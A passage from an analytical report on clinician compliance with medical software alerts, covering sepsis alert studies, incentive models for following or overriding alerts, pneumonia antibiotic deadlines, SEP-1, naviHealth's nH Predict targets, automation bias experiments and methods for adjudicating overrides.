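Many hospitals made other changes along with the alert, such as adding a rapid response team or a ready-made set of orders. For time to antibiotics, Kim and colleagues found statistical signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In the largest study in their pool, with 5,796 patients in 2009 and 2010, the alert led to more lactate tests but no fewer deaths. Together with SCREEN, the pooled figures make it likely that some sepsis alerts reduce mortality a little. But the figures can't show that a hospital with a higher compliance rate will have fewer deaths, because neither review compared hospitals by how often doctors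 followed the alerts.

### Warnings left unresolved in Nairobi

In 2025, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, an assistant based on a large language model. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes and plans during a visit and marks them green, yellow or red. Red means that the model has found a problem serious enough for the clinician to deal with before going on. The study tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last rating of the visit was red. This is an override rate with the useful difference that a clinician who closes a warning and then fixes the problem doesn't count as having ignored it.

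The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The share of visits left in red also fell in that group as Penda coached its staff in using the tool. Patients' later reports of how they felt did not differ significantly between the groups.

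The physicians' error ratings are more informative than the colours, because the same model issues the red warnings and classifies them as resolved. A clinician can clear a warning by correcting a wrong diagnosis, adding a detail missing from the note, or ordering a test the patient doesn't need. The physicians rated errors independently of the model, but they worked from the notes, which the assistant may have improved more than it improved the care. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit would be hard to detect in patients' own reports. The study supports giving clinicians the assistant, but it doesn't show that the clinicians who leave fewer visits in red are the better ones.

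### Designs that separate complying from the kind of case

Researchers can't ethically order doctors to follow alerts at random, but they can randomize which patients' alerts doctors see. The software shows the alert for half of the flagged patients and only logs it for the other half. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the effect of showing the alert. With one more assumption, researchers can also estimate the effect of the treatment that the alert prompts.

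Suppose 2,000 patients trigger an alert. When it is visible, 60% of them get treatment within three hours and 9% die. When it is silent, 40% get treatment within three hours and 10% die. Dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in prompt treatment gives

(9% − 10%) / (60% − 40%) = −5%

or five fewer deaths for every 100 patients who got prompt treatment because of the alert. Statisticians call random display an instrumental variable in this calculation. Patients who would have had prompt treatment anyway are in both halves and cancel out, as do patients whom doctors would not have treated promptly in either case. The result applies to the patients whose treatment the alert changed, which is the group a hospital wants to know about.

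The calculation assumes that the alert affects survival only through prompt treatment, and that it never causes a doctor to delay treatment that would otherwise have been prompt. The first assumption is doubtful for real alerts. In SCREEN, the visible alert was associated with more fluids, blood cultures and antibiotics in 2019–21, so dividing by the change in any one of them would attribute to it any effects of the others. The estimate also becomes very imprecise if the alert hardly changes treatment, because the divisor is then close to zero.

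Silent alerts, which doctors never see, allow another check. Among patients with a silent alert, the analyst compares survival between those who happened to get antibiotics within three hours and those who did not. Nobody can have complied with the alert, so any gap in survival comes from the kind of case and from early treatment itself. If this gap is as large as the one between followed and overridden alerts on wards where doctors can see them, compliance with the alert explains none of the gap on those wards. A hospital that runs a new alert silently for a few months before launch, as the TREWS team did in 2018–19 to check alert volumes, already has most of the data for this test.

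The suicide screening trial compared pop-up and passive versions of one alert. A similar trial with enough patients to measure outcomes would show whether the additional compliance benefited patients.

When a trial is impossible, analysts can compare patients who score just below the alert's threshold with patients who score just above it. If an alert fires at a score of 6, the two groups are nearly the same, but only the higher-scoring group gets the alert. This works as long as nobody can manipulate the score, but it provides little information about patients far above the threshold, who are often at greatest risk. Analysts can also compare the patients of doctors who usually follow alerts with those of doctors who usually override them, in settings where patients seldom choose their doctor, such as an emergency department at night. However, doctors who follow alerts may differ in other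 ways, as they probably did in the TREWS hospitals.

If the comparison has to rest on what doctors chose to do, how the analyst counts patients can still bias it. A patient who dies two hours after an alert can't have it confirmed in the third hour, so the death is counted in the unconfirmed group and makes confirmation look protective. Starting the comparison at three hours, with only patients still alive and in hospital, removes this error. Expert review of whether each override was appropriate separates sound dismissals from missed alerts, and researchers have already linked the appropriateness of overrides to drug harm in intensive care. The analysis should follow every patient who triggered an alert, with or without the disease, and count side effects of treatment as well as deaths.

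## How these measures can reward following the system

A hospital that treats compliance as a sign of good care may reward it, for example by including each doctor's compliance rate in an annual appraisal. Doctors then have a reason to follow alerts that has nothing to do with the patient. How much this distorts their decisions depends on how sure they are that the alert is right, how bad it would be to follow a wrong alert or override a right one, and how much they care about the reward.

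### What a reward does to the decision

Let q be the clinician's probability that the alert is right for this patient. Let F be the harm of following a wrong alert and O the harm of overriding a right one, measured on the same scale. Following the alert does an expected harm of (1 − q)F, because the harm occurs only if the alert is wrong. Overriding it does an expected harm of qO. The patient is better off if the clinician follows the alert whenever

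(1 − q)F < qO, which means q > F / (F + O)

Suppose F = 2 and O = 8, so missing a real case is four times as bad as treating a false one. The threshold is then 2/10, or 0.2. The clinician should follow the alert if it has more than a one in five chance of being right, even when it is probably wrong.

Now add a reward b for following the alert, in the same units. It stands for the amount of expected harm to the patient that the clinician would accept, knowingly or not, in exchange for the credit. The clinician now follows the alert when

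(1 − q)F − b < qO, which means q > (F − b) / (F + O)

A clinician who knows only that the alert fired would set q equal to the alert's PPV. The table applies the rule to PPVs of 7% and 30% from the invented sepsis alert and 12% from the 2021 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model.

| Reward b | Threshold | PPV of 7% | PPV of 12% | PPV of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Override | Override | Follow |
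| 1 | 0.1 | Override | Follow | Follow |
| 2 | 0 | Follow | Follow | Follow |

At a PPV of 12%, following the alert causes an expected harm of 1.76, compared with 0.96 for overriding it. A clinician who follows it for the credit therefore adds 0.8 units of harm on average. Under this rule the added harm per alert can't exceed b, so a small reward does little damage in any one case, but the harm can add up because a busy alert can fire thousands of times a year. Once b is as large as F, the threshold reaches zero, and the clinician has no reason to override an alert with any chance of being right.

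Avoiding extra work can reward compliance, just as a bonus can. If a nurse has to phone a doctor before overriding an alert, complying avoids the call. The extra steps in the 2010 warfarin trial favoured compliance in the same way.

### Deadlines and waiting for a test

A time target has a similar effect when a test could settle the question. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia and can either give antibiotics now or wait for a scan that will show for certain whether the patient has it. Let q now be the probability of pneumonia. Treating now does harm F if the patient doesn't have pneumonia, and waiting does harm D, the cost of the delay, if the patient does. Waiting is better for the patient when

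qD < (1 − q)F, which means q < F / (F + D)

With F = 2 and D = 1, the doctor should wait for the scan if q, the probability of pneumonia, is below 0.67. Suppose the scan will come after the deadline for antibiotics, and the hospital penalizes the doctor by p for each patient with pneumonia who gets them late. The doctor will then wait only if q is below F / (F + D + p), which is 0.5 when p = 1. For a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia, waiting does less expected harm than treating immediately (0.6 against 0.8), but the penalty raises the doctor's expected loss from waiting to 1.2.

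Under this target, a doctor who is sure that the patient doesn't have pneumonia can still wait without expecting a penalty, because the penalty applies only to real cases. If the clock started at an alert and every override counted as a failure, the doctor would be penalized for waiting whatever the scan showed. The threshold would then be (F − p) / (F + D), which is 0.33 when p = 1 and zero when p = 2.

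### Antibiotics within four hours

The best-documented test of this argument involved a deadline but no alert. American guidelines from 2003 recommended antibiotics within four hours for patients admitted with pneumonia. From 2004, hospitals publicly reported how often they met that deadline, and some insurers tied payments to the results.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the guidelines.

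| | January–June 2003 | January–June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Final diagnosis of pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |

More patients got antibiotics on time, but a smaller share turned out to have pneumonia. By these percentages, about 151 patients in the 2003 period and 188 in the 2005 period had a final diagnosis of pneumonia, so the later period had 120 more admissions for pneumonia but only about 37 more confirmed cases. Mortality did not differ significantly. The public score included only patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so it left out the roughly 131 patients in the 2005 period whose diagnosis was not confirmed.

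Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients from before and after the official time limit for giving antibiotics fell from eight hours to four. Diagnosis was worse under the shorter limit. The odds that a patient met set criteria for pneumonia at admission were 39% lower, and the discharging doctor agreed with the emergency doctor's diagnosis in 66.9% of cases, down from 74.5%. The mean time to antibiotics went from 167 to 158 minutes, which was no clear gain in speed.

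National data are more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a representative US survey of 13,042 emergency visits for respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals with better timing scores in 2005 mainly had shorter waits for all patients, which is a real improvement in care.

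The two sets of findings differ partly because the studies counted different patients. Kanwar and colleagues and Welker and colleagues started from patients already diagnosed with pneumonia, while the national study started from everyone with a cough or trouble breathing. If doctors across the country had begun diagnosing pneumonia much more freely, the national study should have found more diagnoses. However, it couldn't check whether the diagnoses were right, and a rise from 10% to 11%, if real, would mean a tenth more pneumonia diagnoses.

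The strength of the incentive may also matter, and payment may be a stronger incentive than publishing scores. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* cites an earlier study of hospitals that had volunteered for a scheme that tied payments to the measure. In that study, hospitals with higher timing scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure or asthma, who usually don't need them. This is only suggestive, because hospitals that volunteered could differ from others in many ways.

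The physician Bob Wachter considered publication alone a strong incentive. On the Society of Hospital Medicine blog in 2008, he called the four-hour limit the first truly dangerous measure of the public reporting era. He and his co-authors argued that emergency doctors used to keep evaluating an uncertain case until the diagnosis was clear, but the limit created a strong incentive to give antibiotics first. Wachter also criticized the evidence behind the limit because it came from patients already known to have pneumonia, for whom q is 1 and waiting for a test has no value.

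Late treatment was also an unreliable sign of carelessness. The physician Karl Miller, commenting on two studies published in 2006, noted that delays were more common when the X-ray was clear, the patient had no fever or the diagnosis was otherwise uncertain. He warned that hospital report cards might therefore misrepresent the quality of care.

The organizations behind the measure later extended the limit to six hours and excluded cases of diagnostic uncertainty, and the society that had written the 2003 guidelines dropped the time limit. Even the six-hour limit had little evidence behind it, according to *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* (2012). Misdiagnosis continued after the four-hour limit ended. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals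 between 2017 and 2020 did not meet the criteria for it. This figure can't be compared with the earlier ones because the criteria differ, but it suggests that a deadline is at most one cause of hasty diagnosis.

### The dispute over SEP-1

SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, combines deadlines with a list of required steps, and it affects what Medicare pays a hospital. A case fails the measure if the hospital misses any one step, so leaving out a test the patient didn't need counts the same as forgetting the antibiotics.

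SEP-1 requires blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, for every patient who meets its criteria. In July 2024 culture bottles ran short, and hospitals had to ration them. In *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) report that SEP-1 compliance fell at two hospitals as doctors ordered fewer cultures. When the researchers reviewed the cases without cultures, they found that doctors had safely avoided most of the missing cultures, with no harm they could detect. The review covered only two hospitals and was done after the fact, but it is good evidence that sound decisions can lower a hospital's SEP-1 compliance.

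The larger dispute is about antibiotics. SEP-1 requires a broad-spectrum antibiotic, one that works against many kinds of bacteria, within three hours of the onset of sepsis. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covers 6.3 million adult inpatients at 241 US hospitals from 2017 to 2021. Half of the prescriptions for two groups of drugs aimed at hard-to-treat bacteria were for suspected sepsis that seemed to have begun before admission. Laboratories found resistant bacteria in only 9.5% of the suspected cases treated with these drugs.

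The other 90% of prescriptions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the doctor has to choose a drug before the laboratory results are in. If every patient had a 9.5% chance of a resistant infection, then by the formula for q, the broader drugs would be right for all of them only if missing such an infection did more than about nine and a half times as much harm as giving a broader drug unnecessarily. That is plausible for a patient in shock, but much less so for one who is stable.

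It is also unclear how much of this prescribing SEP-1 caused, since all of these data come from after its introduction in 2015. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* reports that lactate testing, which SEP-1 also requires, rose from 55.1% of patients with suspected sepsis in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017. But testing was already rising before SEP-1, and the measure did not change the trend. Whether it caused even a one-time jump in testing depends on the statistical model. Antibiotic use could also have been rising already, so critics need more evidence than a rise after 2015 to show that SEP-1 increased it.

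Evidence on harm from faster treatment is limited. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, the 2026 review of sepsis pathways, found only three studies that reported adverse effects. One found no rise in resistant infections or *Clostridioides difficile*. Another found that the odds of any emergency patient getting antibiotics rose by 8%, with no increase in harm from the drugs. In the third, the share of patients with multidrug-resistant bacteria rose from 0.35% to 0.72% after a campaign for earlier antibiotics. These studies don't settle whether faster treatment causes harm, partly because resistance can build up over years and harm patients outside the study.

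SEP-1 also seems to penalize hospitals for difficult cases. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025), a study of 590 patients, those whose care failed the measure were older and sicker. They more often arrived confused, without a fever, or with another acute illness that was not an infection. Patients whose care met the measure were less likely to die, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for such differences. Doctors most need time to think when treating these complex cases, but a hospital that wants a better score has a reason to rush them.

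### Staff judged against an algorithm

The pneumonia limit and SEP-1 reward hospitals for meeting a standard, whether or not any software recommends the treatment. Health insurance offers a closer parallel to a compliance target. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing home stays for several of these plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others.

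Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth set its case managers a target based on this estimate. In 2022, their patients' stays had to remain within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 the company tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined days, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to add up to less than 101 days.

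Adding up the days lets some patients stay longer than predicted, but at the expense of others. Suppose the algorithm predicts ten days for each of ten patients, and one catches pneumonia and stays for 18. To meet the target, the other nine must then leave a total of seven days early. The 2023 target also included "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If the company counted these stays at their actual length, a patient who returned to hospital after three days would have improved the case manager's score by freeing up seven days for the rest.

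Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors focused heavily on these numbers. Amber Lynch said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork. The company's doctors made the final decisions to end payment, but a case manager had to ask for an extension first. The former case managers said that managers refused most of these requests. Pressure to meet the targets could therefore affect patients before any doctor made a decision.

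UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and missing it only led supervisors to look into why. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence for how much it mattered is weaker because it rests largely on three former employees, two of them anonymous.

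The length of a patient's stay also doesn't necessarily show whether the prediction was right. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that people leave nursing homes for many reasons besides recovery, such as running out of money. An algorithm trained on past stays can predict when a typical patient left, but a particular patient may not be able to go home safely by then. A target based on the prediction ignores that difference.

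Later data give further reason to doubt naviHealth's decisions but don't isolate the effect of the target. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

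Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appealed denials can't be treated as the error rate for all denials. Across all 19 insurers in the review, patients appealed 18% of denials in June 2024 and won 95% of those appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore range from about 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 99%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The "90% error rate" in news stories about nH Predict has the same weakness. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an October 2026 newsletter article, the figure comes from a 2023 lawsuit and refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The court let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead in February 2025, and the case is still pending.

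### Nurses who disagreed with the alert

Some nurses have described pressure to follow sepsis alerts. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, reports a case from a few years earlier involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, the usual treatment. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and worried that her kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

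In June 2023, Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for possible sepsis, but Beebe was sure it was a false alarm caused by the effects of his leukaemia. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew blood for a test, which came back negative.

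These cases differ in how much harm compliance could do. A blood test carries a small risk of infection and some cost, while missing sepsis in a patient with leukaemia could be fatal. With F = 0.1 and O = 8, the threshold is about 1%, so the test may have been worth doing even though Beebe was probably right. In Hart's case, F was large because the fluids could have killed the patient. She might have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, and still have been unsuited to the standard treatment.

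UC Davis disputed Beebe's account of its rules, saying that the steps after a sepsis alert were recommended but not required, and that it would discipline a nurse for an override only if it blatantly violated standards of care. Beebe and UC Davis could both be telling the truth as they understand it. The reward in the formula is whatever the clinician believes is at stake, so a nurse who expects punishment for an override will act on that belief even if the written policy is lenient.

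Becker's Hospital Review also cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. In the 2023 report, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' interest. Of those, 31% (about 78 people, or 7% of all respondents) said they weren't allowed to override it, and another 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the answers don't show whether the nurses were right about the patients.

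These reports make it credible that some nurses feel pressured to comply, but none mentions a target for the compliance rate. The pressure came from protocols, approval rules and supervisors, which would exist even if nobody calculated a rate.

### Deference without any reward

Automation bias can lead clinicians to defer to software even when they gain nothing by it. Researchers usually test for this bias by deliberately giving some wrong advice and measuring how often people follow it.

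The largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working system. The scale also has several categories, some close together, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer.

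Newer experiments that record people's own judgment first have found smaller effects. In a 2025 study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

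We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often an AI must be right to help. If the gains and losses stayed the same, all participants together would break even with an AI that was right 26% of the time (4.8 / 18.2), and students with one that was right 42% of the time (9.6 / 22.6). People would probably trust a worse AI less, so the true figures could be lower. The estimate also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine.

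*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports that AI advice generally improved diagnoses but produced an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate counts cases in which a participant made a correct assessment alone and then abandoned it for wrong advice, so it is close to the definition of deference. Participants with more experience and more confidence in their own ability relied on the system less. Experience also reduced the effect in the mammography experiment but did not remove it.

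Warnings may not be enough to stop clinicians from relying too much on a system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when advice is harder to check, and showing the reasons behind it doesn't reliably help. This is relevant to risk scores, which can be harder to check at the bedside than a drug interaction.

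One remedy is selective prediction, in which the software withholds advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned clinicians to ordinary or selective AI advice. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the overall damage from automation bias but led to more missed cases.

Automation bias and a compliance target can together cause a mistake that neither would cause alone. Automation bias raises the clinician's estimate of q, while a reward for compliance lowers the threshold that q has to exceed. Suppose the evidence at the bedside supports a q of 0.08, but the alert's confident display makes the clinician estimate 0.15. With F = 2 and O = 8, the threshold is 0.2, so the clinician still rightly overrides the alert. A reward of 1 lowers the threshold to 0.1, and the clinician mistakenly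 follows the alert. Without automation bias, the clinician would have estimated 0.08 and overridden the alert despite the reward.

The experiments can't show how often this happens, because they did not reward participants for agreeing with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Clinicians who are accountable for the patient's outcome may check advice more carefully, while those who are accountable for their compliance rate have less reason to.

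### When pressure to comply helps patients

Clinicians override some correct alerts. In the TREWS hospitals, doctors dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis in 2018–20. Pharmacists in Riyadh judged more than half of the "new drug allergy" overrides they reviewed from 2015 to 2017 to be unjustified. If many overrides are mistakes, more compliance could save lives, and a hospital that refuses to put any pressure on clinicians to comply is accepting those mistakes.

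Following an alert takes effort, such as reading it, changing the order and explaining the change to the patient. If the clinician counts that effort as a loss of c, the threshold rises to (F + c) / (F + O). With F = 2, O = 8 and c = 1, the clinician follows only alerts with a q above 0.3, even though following those with a q between 0.2 and 0.3 would benefit patients on average. A reward of 1 for following an alert would offset the effort and bring the threshold back to 0.2.

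In practice, the right reward would be hard to set because the hospital would have to know c, which differs between alerts and between a quiet morning and a crowded night shift. A single reward for all alerts would also be too large for some. When alerts take almost no effort to follow and a wrong response does little harm, even a small reward makes it worthwhile to follow every one. Making a good alert easier to follow would reduce c directly, without rewarding anyone for following bad ones.

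A target can also reward staff for responding to an alert without favouring either decision. A nurse at a Kaiser hospital told Scientific American that staff had to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, though he estimated that about half were false. This takes time away from other patients. But staff meet the requirement whether or not they agree with the alert, so the reward appears on both sides of the formula and cancels out. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications*, a 2021 student project, describes a hospital network that set a goal for nurses to tell a doctor about a sepsis alert within 60 minutes. That goal puts some pressure on nurses to pass on alerts they doubt, but it leaves the decision to treat with the doctor.

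Using the compliance rate only to tune software removes the pressure to comply. If analysts just find and repair alerts with many overrides, clinicians gain nothing by complying, so b is zero. Clinicians may even have a reason to override bad alerts, since that helps analysts find them. This depends on clinicians believing that their managers won't use the same logs for appraisals.

### The missing evidence

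No study described here tested whether a compliance target makes clinicians defer to an alert. The pneumonia studies involved a target without any software, while participants in the automation bias experiments used software but had no target to meet. naviHealth had both, but Ross and Herman's documents can't show how patients would have fared with the same predictions but no target. The nurses described pressure in individual cases, so their accounts don't show how common it is.

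To test directly whether rewarding compliance leads staff to follow alerts they should override, researchers could use the same alert on all wards and tell staff on randomly chosen wards that their compliance rate will count in their appraisals. Experts who don't know which ward a case came from would then review both followed and overridden alerts. Most reviews examine only overrides, so they miss cases where staff wrongly followed an alert.

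The researchers could also take a sample of alerts and ask clinicians, before they respond to each one, how likely it is to be right. If the incentive works as the formula predicts, the extra compliance on the wards with a target should come mostly from alerts that clinicians doubted. If it comes mostly from alerts that clinicians believed but would otherwise have put off, the target is overcoming delay or reluctance to make the effort, and patients probably benefit.

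## How reviewers decide whether an override was justified

To decide whether a clinician was right to override an alert, a reviewer has to read the patient's record and work out the right response, a process called adjudication. In 2012, Allison McCoy and colleagues published a framework in which reviewers judge the alert and the clinician's response separately. They tried it on kidney alerts at Vanderbilt University Hospital in Nashville. The work grew out of McCoy's doctoral dissertation, *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (2010), which includes the reviewers' instructions.

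### From alert to verdict

The Vanderbilt alert fired when creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dl in a patient taking a drug that can injure the kidneys or that builds up when they fail. The doctor could change the dose, stop the drug, mark the dose as correct, or defer the decision.

If the alert fires for a patient on vancomycin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, the reviewer first decides whether the alert should have appeared. It should not have appeared if the doctor had already lowered the dose or the laboratory had made an error. The reviewer then decides whether the alert needed a response within 48 hours.

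Next, a computer program searches the record for what the doctor did. If the doctor kept deferring the alert, the program looks for any change to the order within 24 hours of the alert's last appearance. This window matters because Vanderbilt doctors often dismissed an alert at first and changed the drug after talking to colleagues. The reviewer decides whether the response was acceptable and notes what response they would have expected. The case is then placed in one of four groups based on the verdicts on the alert and the response.

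Two kidney specialists reviewed 487 alerts for 300 patients admitted between November 2007 and October 2008, and a third helped settle their disagreements. The table uses the framework's names for the groups, and its counts come from McCoy's totals by subtraction.

| November 2007–October 2008 | Response acceptable | Response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant (391)** | Success: 317 | Non-adherence: 74 |
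| **Alert not relevant (96)** | Justified override: 88 | Unintended adverse consequence: 8 |

Non-adherence here means a missed alert, and an unintended adverse consequence is usually mistaken compliance.

The doctors looked much worse when judged by their clicks alone. According to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news summary of the 2012 paper, they initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts (82%), but changed or stopped the drug within 24 hours in 228 cases (47% of all 487 alerts). The reviewers found 74 missed alerts in the 2007–08 sample, less than a fifth of the number of initial overrides.

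Of the 82 unacceptable responses in 2007–08, 74 were to relevant alerts, and most were failures to act. McCoy had expected irrelevant alerts to lead doctors to make mistakes, but the result is less surprising given that doing nothing is usually both the right response to an irrelevant alert and the easiest.

The boundaries between the groups are less clear than the table suggests. For 22 of the 96 alerts from 2007–08 that the reviewers considered irrelevant, they still expected the doctor to change the dose or its timing, and for another 13 they expected the doctor to stop the drug. This seems to conflict with the instructions, which would make a change of treatment after an irrelevant alert unacceptable. "Justified override" is also an imprecise name for the 88 acceptable responses to irrelevant alerts. Doctors eventually stopped the drug in 52 of the 96 cases, and therefore in at least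 44 of the 88, though perhaps only because the course had finished.

The question about urgency made no difference because the reviewers considered every relevant alert urgent. It would matter more for a vaccine reminder, which a doctor can reasonably leave until the next visit.

### Passive alerts in Seoul

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, used the framework in the emergency department of a large teaching hospital in Seoul. The alerts were passive, each a line of text that appeared before the doctor confirmed the order. Between August 2019 and June 2020, doctors placed 374,133 drug orders and received 39,286 alerts.

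The researchers picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, most of them about doses. They left out drug interactions and alerts that were too hard to judge. For each alert, they drew ten cases logged as overridden and up to ten logged as not overridden, for totals of 200 and 182. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse agreed on criteria for each alert, reviewed cases independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. Because passive alerts don't collect reasons for overrides, the panel could also judge a case "nondecidable".

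| August 2019–June 2020 | Followed | Overridden | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant (28)** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert not relevant (354)** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

In the 2019–20 sample, the panel judged only 28 of the 382 alerts relevant. Doctors overrode more than half of those, but because they also overrode nearly all the irrelevant ones, the panel approved 92.4% of their responses.

The log recorded 200 overrides in the 2019–20 sample, but the panel found 355. At least 155 of the 182 cases logged as not overridden (85%) were therefore overrides by the panel's count, because doctors had cancelled the orders and then re-entered them within 48 hours.

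Because so many overrides were hidden, the log's two groups contained nearly the same share of relevant alerts. The panel found 14 relevant alerts among the 200 logged overrides from 2019–20 (7%) and 14 among the other 182 (8%). The log would therefore have been almost no help to a manager trying to find the alerts that doctors considered useful.

An earlier study by the same group used only the log and put the department's override rate at 61.9%. The 2022 paper reports 92.9% and attributes much of the difference to the chart review. But the hospital had also changed the database behind its alerts, and the newer sample contained only alerts that doctors often overrode. Because of that selection, the 7% of alerts that were relevant is not an estimate for the whole department.

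The 48-hour rule can also misclassify a followed alert as an override. This happens, for example, when a doctor stops a drug because of a kidney alert and prescribes it again the next day, after the patient's kidneys have recovered.

The study defined an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the physician with the prescription. Taken literally, this definition would rule out missed alerts, because an alert that the doctor ignored didn't help with anything. The panel did find 15 missed alerts, so it can't have applied the definition literally, but another panel might.

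### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. McCoy's dissertation uses a common scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

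Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer gives each verdict. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 overrides and agree on 90 of them. Each reviewer considers 90 of the overrides justified in the first column below, and 50 in the second.

| | Mostly justified | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say justified | 85 | 45 |
| Both say unjustified | 5 | 45 |
| Reviewers disagree | 10 | 10 |
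| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The reviewers disagree equally often in both columns, but kappa is much lower in the first because two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. A low kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were careless. But the ten disagreements matter more in the first column, where both reviewers found only five overrides unjustified.

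At Vanderbilt, the two kidney specialists agreed on the relevance of 85% of the alerts from 2007–08 (κ = 0.46) and on 78% of the responses (κ = 0.37). In Seoul, the kappas for the 2019–20 cases were 0.47 for alerts and 0.28 for responses. Park and colleagues don't give the percentage agreement, but if two reviewers each considered 7% of the alerts relevant, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they disagreed on about 27 of the 382. That is nearly as many as the 28 alerts that the panel finally called relevant.

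The Seoul panel can therefore be confident that most of the alerts it saw were irrelevant, but much less confident about which ones were relevant. A hospital could safely use the panel's verdicts to decide which alerts to redesign, but would struggle to defend using a single verdict to tell a doctor that they had missed an alert, because a different panel might well have decided otherwise.

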